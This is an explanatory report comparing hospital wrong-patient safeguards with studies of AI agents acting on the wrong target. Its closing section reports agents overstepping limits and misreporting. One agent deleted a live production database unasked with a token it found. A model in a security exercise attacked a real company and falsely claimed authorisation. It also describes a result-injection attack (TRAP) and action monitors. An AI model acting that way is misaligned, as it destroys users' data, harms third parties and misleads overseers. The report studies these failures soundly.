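| Unadjusted odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.72 (0.57 to 0.89) | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.65) |
| Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.57 (0.52 to 0.61) | 0.60 (0.48 to 0.75) |

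Staff did not choose at random which patients to photograph. In both Boston and Atlanta, sicker patients were less likely to have a picture, probably because staff had less time to take one and some patients were too ill to be asked. But severity had opposite effects on the risk of error in the two places. In Boston, the odds of a wrong-patient order for the most urgent patients were about a third of those for patients in the middle triage category, perhaps because doctors paid the most urgent patients more attention. Photographs therefore went more often to patients at higher risk, and the unadjusted result understates the benefit of photographs. In Atlanta, intensive care sessions had about twice the odds of an error, so the unadjusted result overstates the benefit.

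Adjusting for severity and other factors moved the two results in opposite directions and left them close to each other. The two studies are stronger evidence together than either is alone, because a simple difference in how ill the patients were can't explain a benefit in both.

Adjustment lowered the Boston odds ratio by a surprising amount, though, from 0.72 to 0.57. Based on the published risk for each triage category, the photographed visits would be only about 4% riskier than the others, which would lower the odds ratio only to 0.69. No other factor in the model has a strong enough effect to explain the rest of the drop. Salmasian and colleagues also repeated the analysis with order sessions and got 0.65 both before and after adjustment, which is probably the safer estimate.

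Other differences between the groups are harder to adjust for. The Atlanta hospitals took photographs at registration desks but not in emergency departments or urgent care, so children with planned admissions were probably more likely to have a photograph. Rzewnicki and colleagues adjusted for the type of ward but not for how the child was admitted. Babies under six months, who are hard to tell apart, also had no photographs. The model assumes that risk falls by the same proportion with each year of age, so it would not fully account for errors being concentrated among the youngest. Repeating the analysis without these babies would show how much they affect the result.

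The overall error rate offers a partial check, because choosing whom to photograph cannot by itself lower it. In Atlanta, the rate was 31.9 events per 100,000 sessions before the programme, 30.2 during a pilot and 24.3 after the full launch. If almost all the sessions with photographs came after the launch, about a third of the sessions in that period had one. An odds ratio of 0.60 would then lower the overall rate by about 13%, but it fell by 24%. Chance or some other improvement could explain the difference. The period before the programme also included the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when hospitals were working in unusual ways.

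Photographs are cheap to add; the Boston department spent less than $1,600 on six handheld devices and accessories. By the end of the study, 46% of orders were for patients with a photograph. Coverage was uneven in Atlanta, where Black patients had 11% lower odds of having a photograph than white patients, and Hispanic patients had 23% lower odds than non-Hispanic patients. The later randomised trial also found fewer errors with photographs, so patients without one are probably missing a real benefit.

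Newborns will need a different measure. According to Montefiore Einstein, parents in the pictograph trial mentioned earlier choose a symbol, such as a rainbow or a lion, that appears on the baby's incubator and in the record.

### Prompts that compare the drug with the diagnosis

Names and photographs work only if the clinician notices them. A diagnosis prompt compares the order with the rest of the record. If a clinician orders a diabetes drug for someone with no recorded diabetes, the system displays a request for a diagnosis, which may help the clinician notice that the wrong chart is open.

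William Galanter and colleagues published a test of such a prompt in 2013. The prompt prevented one wrong-patient error per 4,000 alerts, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Indication-based prescribing prevents wrong-patient medication errors in computerized provider order entry (CPOE)*. If each alert took only five seconds, clinicians would spend about five and a half hours on alerts for each error prevented. The same kind of prompt caught mix-ups between drugs with similar names more often, with 176 errors caught in 127,458 alerts, or one per 724.

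Lambert (2022), in *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems*, reports a larger study at hospitals and clinics in New York and Chicago. His team analysed weekly rates for 33 weeks before the launch and 65 weeks after it. This design, an interrupted time series, fits a line that can change at the launch:

rate = a + b × week + c × (0 before launch, 1 after) + d × weeks since launch

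Here b is the existing trend, c is the immediate jump, and d is any change in the trend afterwards. An ordinary before-and-after comparison would mix all three.

The team counted retract-and-reorder events and abandon-and-reorder events, in which a clinician starts an order, abandons it before signing and orders the same drug for another patient within 10 minutes. Abandon-and-reorder events rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders that met the criteria for a prompt. Lambert treats the rise as an improvement because each event is an error the clinician caught before signing.

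The rise of 120 equals one extra catch per 830 prompts. The fitted immediate jump was smaller, at 78, or one per 1,280, with a 95% interval from about one per 650 to one in tens of thousands. Galanter's figure of one per 4,000 is well within that interval.

Some of the rise may also have come from irritated clinicians who gave up on an order because of the prompt and then happened to order the same drug for the next patient, but this probably doesn't explain all of it. Clinicians abandoned 10.2% of all orders for the study drugs before the launch and 10.5% afterwards. Even if prompts caused every extra abandonment, clinicians would have abandoned prompted orders only about a quarter more often, while abandon-and-reorder events rose by 77%.

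The study found no change in retract-and-reorder events. Lambert suggests that orders abandoned before signing and orders cancelled afterwards may have different causes. But the study could hardly have detected a change. The baseline rate was only about 13 per 100,000 completed orders, and roughly one order in eight triggered a prompt. If the prompts had halved the errors in those orders, the overall rate would have fallen by about 0.8 per 100,000, while the standard error of the estimated jump was 3.2.

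How often a prompt appears depends heavily on how complete the records are. Before the launch, 65% of completed orders for the study drugs at one New York hospital would have triggered a prompt, compared with 7% in the Chicago system. Part of this difference was because the Chicago system didn't prompt for drugs that the patient had taken before. When 65% of orders would trigger a prompt, a missing diagnosis is almost no help in judging whether the chart is the right one.

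The prompts also improved the records. Clinicians added a diagnosis after about 65% of qualifying orders, up from 20%, and reviewers judged roughly nine in ten of these diagnoses accurate. But a doctor who has the wrong chart open can satisfy the prompt by entering the intended patient's diagnosis in it. The order then goes through, the wrong patient's record contains a false diagnosis, and the next mistaken order for the same drug may not trigger a prompt.

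### Wristband scans and what they compare

Barcode scanning comes later, when a nurse is about to give a drug or take blood. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (Barakat and Franklin, 2020) describes the steps at a London hospital. The nurse opens a patient's medication record on a computer cart and scans the patient's wristband. The screen then lists that patient's drugs, and the nurse scans each package. If the wristband or the package doesn't match, a warning appears.

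The researchers watched morning drug rounds on two surgical wards. Nurses checked identity for 35 of 47 patients (74%) on the ward without scanners and for all 43 on the ward with them. The study is small, and the wards may have differed in other ways. It measured how often nurses checked identity, not how often a patient got someone else's drug.

A scan can prevent a nurse from giving Mr Adams the tablets ordered for Mr Brown. But it passes a drug ordered in the wrong chart, because it makes only two comparisons:

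wristband = patient on the order, and package = drug on the order

If the doctor enters Mr Adams's heparin order in Mr Brown's chart, the nurse scans Mr Brown's wristband and the heparin, and both match the order. The scan may even make the error harder to catch. Barakat and Franklin suspected that some nurses no longer thought they needed to check details such as expiry dates, and a nurse who relies on the scanner that much may also be less likely to wonder why Mr Brown needs heparin.

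The best evidence that scanning prevents identity errors comes from blood samples. In a "wrong blood in tube" error, the blood comes from someone other than the person named on the label, which can lead to a fatal transfusion. *Electronic patient identification for sample labeling reduces wrong blood in tube errors* (Kaufman, Dinh and colleagues) compared 16 hospitals that identified patients manually with four that used electronic identification for some or all samples.

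| | Manual | Electronic |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | More than 1.6 million | More than 0.5 million |
| Errors detected | 1 in 10,110 | 1 in 35,806 |
| Estimated errors, including those missed | 1 in 3,046 | 1 in 14,606 |

The last row gives an estimate that nobody has managed to make for wrong-patient orders. A laboratory detects the error when the blood group differs from the patient's earlier result. It misses the error if the two people share a blood group or if there is no earlier result. Researchers can measure how often each of these happens and correct for it. The corrections imply that the laboratories detected about 30% of errors at the manual sites and 41% at the electronic ones.

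The nearly fivefold difference may not be entirely due to the scanners. Only four hospitals used them, rates varied widely between sites, and a hospital that invests in scanners may also train its staff better. Kaufman and colleagues also compared rates before and after hospitals introduced electronic identification. This comparison avoids the problem of differences between hospitals, but other changes over time could still have affected the rates.

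Reports that don't count correct samples provide even less evidence about effectiveness. In *Near Miss*, part of the annual report of the UK's transfusion safety scheme, Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy (2026) describe a record 992 of these errors in 2025. Staff had written the label by hand in 86% of the cases where the method was known. If staff also write 86% of all labels by hand, this figure is no evidence that handwriting adds risk.

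### Copied wristbands and earlier mistakes

Scanning a barcode helps confirm a patient's identity only if the barcode is on the patient. Three of the London nurses scanned a sticker from the patient's notes instead, because infection rules kept nurses from taking the cart into side rooms. They confirmed each patient's identity by checking the wristband by eye, but the scan contributed nothing. According to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, Ross Koppel and colleagues documented 15 kinds of workaround, including fixing patients' barcodes to computer carts and carrying several patients' prescanned drugs at once.

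When a nurse scans a copy, the computer compares a record with a label printed from that same record, so the two will match no matter which patient is in the bed.

Dunbar and Kaufman (2022), in *Factors associated with wrong blood in tube errors*, collected 331 errors from 36 centres in 11 countries and could classify the causes of 260. In 43 of these, staff had an electronic identification system but skipped it or used it incorrectly, for instance by scanning a wristband that wasn't attached to the patient. Another seven errors were partly due to limitations of the systems themselves, such as software that kept a patient's details on the handheld device after staff abandoned the collection.

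Correct scanning doesn't help if the identity was wrong from the start. Dunbar and Kaufman found eight errors in which staff had registered the wrong patient and five in which the patient wore the wrong wristband. Rosa and colleagues describe a midwife who registered a pregnant woman under the hospital number of another woman with the same name and year of birth. The midwife noticed that the date of birth didn't match, assumed it was a clerical error and changed it in the other woman's record. A wristband printed from that record would have scanned without an error. The laboratory caught the mistake because the blood group didn't match the earlier result, which the midwife had not changed.

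Some hospitals create this kind of evidence by requiring a second, separately drawn sample from patients with no earlier blood group on file. These check samples detected 38 of the 331 errors. US and UK guidelines waive the second sample where an electronic system is in use, but Dunbar and Kaufman suggest that hospitals may want to keep it. Two samples taken at the same time would share the same mistake, and staff had taken both samples together in two of the errors.

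### Evidence grades in the US guide

The updated SAFER Guide on patient identification gives each practice one of four grades. Weatherford and colleagues use "required" for practices that law or regulation mandates and "strong" for those supported by studies that show improvements. They use "medium" for practices supported by common sense, expert opinion or reports of harm where the practice was absent, and "low" for those supported only by being common in high-performing organisations.

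| Practice | Grade |
|---|---|
| Temporary unique identifiers when normal registration is impossible | Required |
| Patient photographs in several places in the record | Strong |
| Barcode or radio-frequency wristbands at key points of inpatient care | Strong |
| Personal patient lists, with adjacent names made visually distinct | Strong |
| Check digits in medical record numbers | Medium |
| Alerts for identical or similar names | Medium |
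| Biometric checks, such as palm-vein scans | Medium |

A check digit is an extra digit calculated from the others. In a simple scheme, it is the last digit of their sum. The digits of 4827 add up to 21, so the full number is 48271. If someone types 48371, the computer rejects it because the first four digits add up to 22 and the number should end in 2. Real schemes usually give each position a different weight so that they also detect swapped digits. A check digit detects a mistyped number, but not a correctly typed number for the wrong patient or a click on the wrong name in a list.

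Name alerts warn staff when they create a record for someone with the same first and last names as an existing patient, or when their search returns patients with similar names. Such an alert might have helped the midwife. But similar names cause few wrong-patient orders and few blood-sample errors. Staff cited similar names in 58 of the 992 UK cases.

The guide's grades describe the type of evidence for a practice, not how well it works. "Strong" covers before-and-after studies as well as randomised trials. "Medium" can include practices that don't work, and the old one-record limit would probably have received that grade before the trial. The guide's 14 headline recommendations include neither ID-reentry nor a forced pause, although ID-reentry reduced errors in a trial.

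Busy shifts could easily explain a small association, such as the 6% rise in the odds of an error with each additional workspace a Boston clinician had open. The association with photographs is much larger. To produce an odds ratio of 0.65 by itself, a hidden factor that doubles the risk would have to affect 54% of the patients without a photograph and none of those with one. Such an imbalance is unlikely, so photographs very probably prevent some errors, even if the true reduction is smaller than 35%. The newborn-name result is much more sensitive to bias. Its interval reaches 0.97, so an unrelated drop in errors of only a few per cent over the same two years would make the result compatible with no effect.

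## Experiments on how agents choose their targets

Researchers who test AI agents write the tasks themselves and decide in advance which target is right, so they can count every wrong choice, including those that no user would have noticed. Hospital researchers usually have to rely on later corrections to find errors. But the error rate in agent tests depends on which tasks the researchers write, so it doesn't measure how often agents choose wrongly in ordinary use.

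### The right tool on the wrong target

Suresh Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tickets. In each task, the agent received an instruction, some tools, and a list of people or objects with details such as owners and dates. They ran every task on five models (two of Amazon's Nova models, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) with each of six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs, or 300 per method.

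Four of the methods required the agent to act. In the simplest, the agent went straight from the instruction to a tool call. Two others first removed tools that seemed irrelevant, and one first retrieved a list of candidate targets. The other two methods let the agent defer, which means asking or stopping instead of acting.

| Method | Right target | Wrong target | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct action | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
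| Tools filtered by meaning | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Tools filtered by the next step needed | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0.0% |
| Candidate targets retrieved first | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Confidence gate | 31.7% | 0.0% | 68.3% |
| Gate plus a record of evidence | 26.0% | 0.0% | 74.0% |

Filtering the tools could do little to help because no agent ever chose the wrong tool. The direct agents had trouble choosing the right person or object. Retrieving candidates made no difference either, probably because these agents could already see the same people and objects.

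The errors came from a minority of the tasks. The number of tasks in each row below follows from the published percentages.

| What made the target unclear | Tasks | Wrong target under direct action |
|---|---|---|
| Timing, such as which of several launch events | 8 | 100% |
| Nothing in the task settles it | 5 | 100% |
| Shared names, or one name used in several systems | 13 | 20% |
| Document versions, similar accounts, near-duplicates, or nothing unclear | 34 | 0% |

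The first two rows contain 13 of the 60 tasks but 65 of the 78 wrong choices. A study with more document-version tasks and fewer timing tasks would have reported a much lower rate from the same models.

The timing tasks also give reason to doubt the answer key. All five models failed all eight tasks, and in many of them the agent rescheduled an internal launch meeting instead of the launch event the researchers had in mind. The models may share a weakness, but the instructions may also have been less clear than the researchers thought. Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that annotators could disagree about when a reference is clear enough to act on.

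### A gate that requires a clear winner

The confidence gate sits between choosing a tool and running it. It works as follows:

1. List the targets that the tool needs. An email needs a recipient, while a thread and an attachment are optional.
2. For each phrase that refers to a target, retrieve every plausible candidate.
3. Score each candidate from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the phrase.
4. Compare the best score, s₁, with the second-best, s₂. The target is resolved only if both of these conditions hold:

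s₁ > τ, and s₁ − s₂ > δ

5. If every required target is resolved, run the call. Otherwise, ask the user a question that mentions how the candidates differ.

Here τ is the minimum score and δ is the minimum lead. Suppose τ is 0.70 and δ is 0.20, and an address book contains Alex Chen from the launch team and Alex Kumar from customer success. With invented scores, the gate would treat four requests like this:

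| Request | Chen | Kumar | Lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Email Alex about the launch" | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | Ask, because the lead is too small |
| "Email Alex on the launch team" | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 | Send to Chen |
| "Email Alexa about the launch" | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Ask, because the best score is too low |
| "Email Alex about the launch", after a week of messages to Chen | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Send to Chen |

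If the user in the last row meant Kumar, the email goes to the wrong person. The gate stops hesitant choices, not confident mistakes.

The minimum lead matters because the scores are separate ratings that don't have to add up to 1. If they were probabilities, a best score above 0.70 would leave less than 0.30 for everyone else, and the lead would always exceed 0.40. True probabilities would also make it possible to set the threshold from costs. With p as the probability that the best candidate is right, the agent should act only if:

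(1 − p) × cost of a wrong target < cost of asking

If a misdirected email is 50 times as bad as asking a question, p has to be above 0.98 for the agent to send it without asking. The experiment can't show how well this threshold would work, because Suresh Babu and Indukuri implemented the gate with prompts that made the model compare candidates. They didn't calibrate the scores, so a score of 0.90 doesn't necessarily mean the choice is right 90% of the time.

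### What zero wrong targets cost

The gate never acted on the wrong target, but that result means little without its deferral rate, since an agent that never acts would achieve the same. It deferred in 205 of its 300 runs. Of these deferrals, 25 were on the 5 tasks (out of 60) that had no recoverable answer. In the other 180, the agent could have found the right answer that the researchers had recorded.

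Comparing the gate with direct action shows what those deferrals prevented, assuming that the agent would otherwise have chosen as it did under direct action:

| Choice under direct action | Gate let the agent act | Gate deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Right target (222 runs) | 95 | 127 |
| Wrong target (78 runs) | 0 | 78 |

The gate deferred in 205 runs. It stopped a wrong choice in 78 of them, a positive predictive value of 38%, and blocked a correct action in the other 127. Deferring in 205 runs picked at random would have stopped about 53 of the 78 wrong choices, so the gate did better than chance.

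The paper nevertheless reports an over-clarification rate of zero for both methods that could defer, because it counts unnecessary questions only on tasks labelled unambiguous. A task with two Alexes and a clue that identifies the right one is labelled "name collision", so an agent that overlooks the clue and asks isn't counted as over-clarifying. At most 15 of the 60 tasks can have been labelled unambiguous, since the stricter gate completed only 78 runs, including all five runs of every unambiguous task. Across all tasks with a recoverable answer, the confidence gate deferred unnecessarily in 180 of 275 runs, or 65%.

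The gate scored 40.0% and direct action 74.0% on the paper's measure of safe success, which gives credit for correct actions and for deferring when no answer is recoverable. That measure treats an unnecessary question as no better than a wrong action. If a wrong action is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a question (205 ÷ 78), the gate is the better choice. Deleting the wrong document or emailing the wrong customer would usually be that much worse than asking, so the gate would be better in those cases if the user's answer leads to the right target. The experiment didn't test whether it does, because nobody answered the agents' questions.

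The comparison was also unfair to the direct agents, because they had instructions to act. Any action on the five unanswerable tasks counted as wrong, which made 25 of the 78 errors unavoidable. Without these tasks, the error rate falls from 26% to 19%. Suresh Babu and Indukuri say that different prompts might have made the direct agents safer. A better comparison would let both groups ask, so that the groups differed only in the gate.

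### What a search shows the agent

The gate also depends on its search returning all the plausible candidates. If two people called Sophia Silva have flight reservations and the search returns only one, the gate has no second score to compare and lets the agent cancel the flight.

Zhao and colleagues tested how much this matters. They wrote 16 requests that each named a record and called for an irreversible action, and they varied what the search returned. The agents could choose not to act. The table gives the share of runs in which they acted, for 36 earlier models and for the newest models available in October 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra).

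| Matching records | What the search returns | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | That record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | The first record only | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | The first record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

Whenever the search count included the second record, the newest models opened it and then never acted. When nothing indicated a second record, they acted almost as often as when only one existed. The note made them cautious even when there was only one record, because it didn't indicate whether a second existed. With a count or a full list, an agent can tell whether there is more than one record.

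More reasoning helped at least one earlier model do this. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b opened the second record in under 10% of runs, compared with over 90% at high effort. At high effort, it also acted in under 5% of runs with two records, while still acting in nearly all runs with one.

What a user says about the records can make a mistaken action more or less likely. Among the 18 earlier models that acted reliably when only one record matched, adding "there is only one" to the request raised the rate of acting when a count showed a second record from 65% to 78%. But when users wrongly said that a folder or similar record was empty, and a count showed that it wasn't, the agents acted less often than when users said nothing (28% against 67%). Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier models check claims about the record they are about to change, but accept claims about other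 records without checking.

The same researchers then looked for wrong targets in tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for an online shop. Its lookup returns the first customer with a given name and zip code. No two customers in the original tasks share both, so the benchmark could not reveal a mix-up. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks and ran them with 13 earlier models. In the results below, the simulated user could give a street address if asked. Two of the lookups return every match, and their figures are averaged over both orders in which the customers could appear.

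| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second customer | – | – | 66.0% |
| First match, which is the other customer | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with streets partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| No account until the street matches | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.5% |

Even two of the newest models changed the wrong account in about one in five conversations when the lookup returned the wrong customer first. No agent made this error when the lookup returned the right customer first. The wrong-account rate therefore shows the effect a collision can have but doesn't measure how often collisions happen.

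The last lookup can't return the wrong account to a truthful user who knows the street, so its design guarantees the zeros. The experiment also showed that this check did not reduce task completion, whereas the confidence gate cut it by more than half. The check avoided that loss because the users in the shop could answer a question that distinguished the two accounts. Most of the original task instructions gave only a name and zip code, and asking for those again would have been useless. In 14 cases the newest models questioned the account and then changed the wrong one anyway. Ten of these changes followed an answer that could not distinguish the accounts, and none followed an answer that could.

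Zhao and colleagues also examined 418 real lookup tools. Among the sampled tools from outside benchmarks that limit the number of results, about two in five don't indicate that more records exist. Nearly all of these return at least ten records, though, so if only two customers matched a search, both would normally be visible. The risk of a hidden match is greater for common names with many matches.

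### Acting before checking

A complete search helps only if the agent runs it and reads the results before acting. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a 656-case benchmark that checks whether agents do this. For example, before refunding a duplicate charge, an agent must establish that this particular charge is a duplicate, that it is eligible for a refund and what the amount is. Reading $49.99 from one charge doesn't establish the amount of another, even if both are $49.99.

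The tests covered five models, each in two harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent). In 131 cases, the agent had to take exactly one action. Depending on the model and harness, the agent acted before gathering all the evidence in 37% to 67% of the runs where it attempted an action. When agents acted after gathering all the evidence, they succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten model-harness combinations and 83% of the time in the tenth.

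An agent can refund the right charge without checking it, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents act on the wrong target. The physicians in the eye-tracking study took a similar risk when they ordered without looking at the patient's details. But the figure does suggest that agents skip the check more often than they misuse its result. Three combinations gave the right verdict on at least 95% of cases when they only had to judge a proposed action, but succeeded in at most 52% of the same cases when they had to investigate and act.

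Lin and colleagues also made a decisive record unavailable in 43 cases. Three combinations of model and harness still acted in about half of them. When the requester said that somebody had already checked the missing record, the agents acted less often, in 6 to 10 of the 43 cases. This seems odd, but it resembles what happened when users wrongly called a folder empty. A definite claim may draw the agent's attention to a record it would otherwise not have considered.

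Two other benchmarks from 2026, both cited by Zhao and colleagues, support the view that agents act too early on unclear references. In CAR-bench, leading models have a consistent success rate below 50% on requests they need to disambiguate, because they act prematurely. In DiscoBench, search agents tend to notice factual errors more easily than ambiguous names.

### Tracing a target back to its source

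A separate program, rather than the agent itself, can check each call before it runs. *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) tested an early version, InferAct, on shopping, household and question-answering tasks. Before a critical action such as clicking "Buy Now", InferAct prompts a model to infer the task from the agent's actions alone, then uses a second prompt to check whether completing that task would also complete the user's. In one example, the user wanted 66-by-66-inch blackout shades and the agent had selected custom-sized ones, so InferAct raised an alert.

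InferAct had the best balance of detection and false alarms in eight of nine combinations of task and model. But it checks only whether the action satisfies the request, so an action can be more specific than the request and still pass. Buying a grey bench satisfies a request for a bench. By the same logic, emailing Alex Kumar satisfies a request to email Alex, even if the user meant Alex Chen. Fang and colleagues assume that requests are clear and leave ambiguous ones to other research.

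A later method asks where each part of a call came from. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, distinguish three kinds of misaligned action:

- Tool level: the user says "request $30 from Daniel" and the agent sends Daniel money.
- Parameter level: the agent uses the right tool but enters $300.
- Interpretation level: the user says "handle it" and the agent pays, although declining would fit the words equally well.

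Their program, ProvenanceGuard, checks for these in order and blocks the call at the first failure. It skips tools that only read information. It first checks whether the tool's documented function fits the agent's current subtask. It then looks in the user's request and earlier tool results for evidence from which each parameter value could follow. For example, a rent payment of $1,700 can follow from "two months" and "$850 a month". Free text, such as the body of an email, needs no source. Finally, it checks the interpretation by prompting a model to list the actions that the context would support, without revealing which one the agent proposed. It blocks the call if the model lists more than one action.

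She and colleagues compared these three stages with two single-prompt checks. One prompt asked only whether the action was misaligned, and the other also asked about sources. They used 11 models as checkers on recorded runs from two benchmarks. The percentages are averages over the checkers.

| Recorded runs | Plain prompt | Prompt about sources | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 misaligned, mostly vague requests: missed | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
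| 62 misaligned, office tasks: missed | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| 34 aligned, same benchmark as the vague requests: flagged | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| 326 successful, office tasks: flagged | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The method did best on vague requests. On the office tasks, the three-stage version missed between 0.3% and 51% of misaligned runs, depending on the checker. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because one benchmark had only 34 aligned runs, and some of the successful office runs may have involved requests that really needed clarifying.

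False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where most actions are presumably fine. If 1 run in 100 were misaligned and the office-task rates applied, then among 10,000 runs the three stages would catch 81 of the 100 misaligned ones and also flag about 1,290 others. About 6% of the flagged runs would be misaligned.

These results don't separate wrong targets from other errors, and tracing sources may work less well for targets than the averages suggest. If the agent searches the address book for "Alex" and picks Kumar, his address has a genuine source and passes the parameter check. The interpretation check should flag this choice because Chen fits equally well. But by definition it considers only alternatives within the agent's own subtask, so if the agent has already planned to "email Alex Kumar", it may have only one action to consider. She and colleagues acknowledge that a bad plan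 can make a wrong action look justified. The check would also miss the ambiguity if the search returned only one of the two men.

### Errors of aim and errors of delivery

In all of these cases the agent itself chooses the target. A call can also name the right target and reach the wrong one, because other software changes the call before it runs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied these delivery errors. They treat the call that the model wrote as the intended action, whatever the user wanted. This lets them separate two questions:

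aiming error: target in the call ≠ target the user meant

delivery error: target the program receives ≠ target in the call

Suppose a user wants to delete a folder called "Q3 Drafts", and some layer of software can lose the quotation marks that hold the two words together:

| Folder in the agent's call | Folder the program receives | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 Drafts | Q3 Drafts | None |
| Q3 Final | Q3 Final | Aiming |
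| Q3 Drafts | Q3 | Delivery |

Yang and colleagues examined 47,828 commands that six developers' coding agents had run on Windows. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. One common alteration merged pairs of backslashes. Of all the altered commands, 80.7% ran without any reported error. Most of the alterations probably left the command's target unchanged, but some alterations do change it. One file server for agents, when told to write to a file called "a:b" on Windows, wrote to a hidden data stream attached to the file "a". In a further group of sessions on Linux, the harness passed commands directly to the shell as an argument, and they arrived unchanged in all 161,214 calls.

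Delivery errors are easier to detect than errors of aim because a computer can compare the call with what the program received, which doesn't require knowing what the user wanted. Yang and colleagues made this comparison without running the command, by having the receiving program's own parser interpret both. Barcode scanning in hospitals likewise detects delivery errors but not errors of aim.

Anyone counting misdirected actions needs to separate an agent's wrong choices from changes made to its commands after it issues them, because a transcript shows the command the agent issued but not the one that arrived. In a sample of 102 failed commands, human reviewers attributed 56 to such changes, while a language model that read the transcripts attributed 97 to the agent. Better target selection would not prevent those 56 failures. In the entity binding study, all the errors were wrong choices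 by the models, since the researchers scored the identifiers that the models wrote.

An agent can also choose the wrong target because it receives information meant for another task. In *TRAP*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a genuine result from one task and delivered it, unaltered, to another. In their example, a status report on order 1837 arrives while the agent is working on a separate task, to cancel order 2941, and the agent cancels 1837 instead. The program receives the call exactly as the agent wrote it, so comparing the call sent with the call received would not reveal the error.

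Across eight models, three agent frameworks and seven settings, an average of 64.9% of these trials ended with a wrong change to the data. The average for each model ranged from 1.9% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while the results differed little between frameworks. The researchers caused every mix-up deliberately, so the rates describe how agents respond to a mix-up. Mix-ups can also happen by accident. Zhi and colleagues cite a published vulnerability in a widely used software kit for agent tools that could send one client's results to another.

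Giving each call an identifier and rejecting any result that didn't match a pending call stopped these errors. In tests with one model and framework, this prevented every wrong change and blocked no legitimate action. The software can make this check because it records which calls are pending. It has no record of which Alex the user meant, so it can't check that choice in the same way.

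## Incidents and review data from deployed agents

Outside experiments, nobody has a record of the correct target for each action, so the evidence on deployed agents comes from accounts of individual incidents and from data on how well people and programs review agents' actions.

### Three cases of mistaken targets

| Case | Intended target | Target hit | Evidence available beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
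| "Clean up old branches" | Possibly only the branches on the user's machine | Branches on the shared server | The agent knew where the branches were, but only the user knew which ones to clean up |
| PocketOS | A storage volume used for testing | The volume with the live customer database | A check of which environments used the volume |
| Security exercise | A fictional company's chat application | A real company with nearly the same name | The model knew the company was real and had no sign that it had agreed to take part |

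Whether the branch case was misdirection or excess depends on which branches the user meant and which ones the agent deleted. Anthropic blames the deletion on a misinterpreted instruction.

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026) how a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database in April 2026. The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a login credential didn't match. To fix this, it deleted a storage volume without being asked, and that volume held the live data. It sent the deletion request to Railway, the hosting company, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

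The request passed the ordinary checks. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the request was authenticated and that the system treated it like any engineer's command. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. Railway later recovered the database and now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions sent by software, as it already did for deletions made on its website.

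When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. If that is accurate, a read-only lookup could have prevented the loss. But the case is only partly misdirection, because even if only staging had used the volume, the agent would have deleted what it intended to and still done something nobody requested.

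The third case happened in an exercise where a model has to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in such exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get what it needed from the fictional company, searched more widely and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It then downloaded and altered the real company's user records. The model made the same mistake in four separate runs.

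Anthropic replayed moments from this incident with extra evidence added, and measured how often the model went on to act against the real company.

| Evidence added | Replays in which the model acted |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note to the model prohibiting access | 0% |

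More proof that the company was real made no difference, because the model had already identified the company as real. It inferred that a system with the right name that was reachable from the exercise must be part of it. Questions about who owned the system or whether the model had permission appeared in only 1.5% of replays. A clinician who matches a patient by name and age makes the same kind of inference, which fails when two patients share both.

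This case is also only partly misdirection. The model confused two companies, but nobody had permitted an attack on the second, which the model found by looking beyond the target it had been working on.

The replays are also a reason to distrust what agents say about their own mistakes. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation, the model answered every time that its actions were not permitted. The PocketOS agent wrote its explanation in reply to an owner who had just lost his data, and that explanation may depend just as much on the question.

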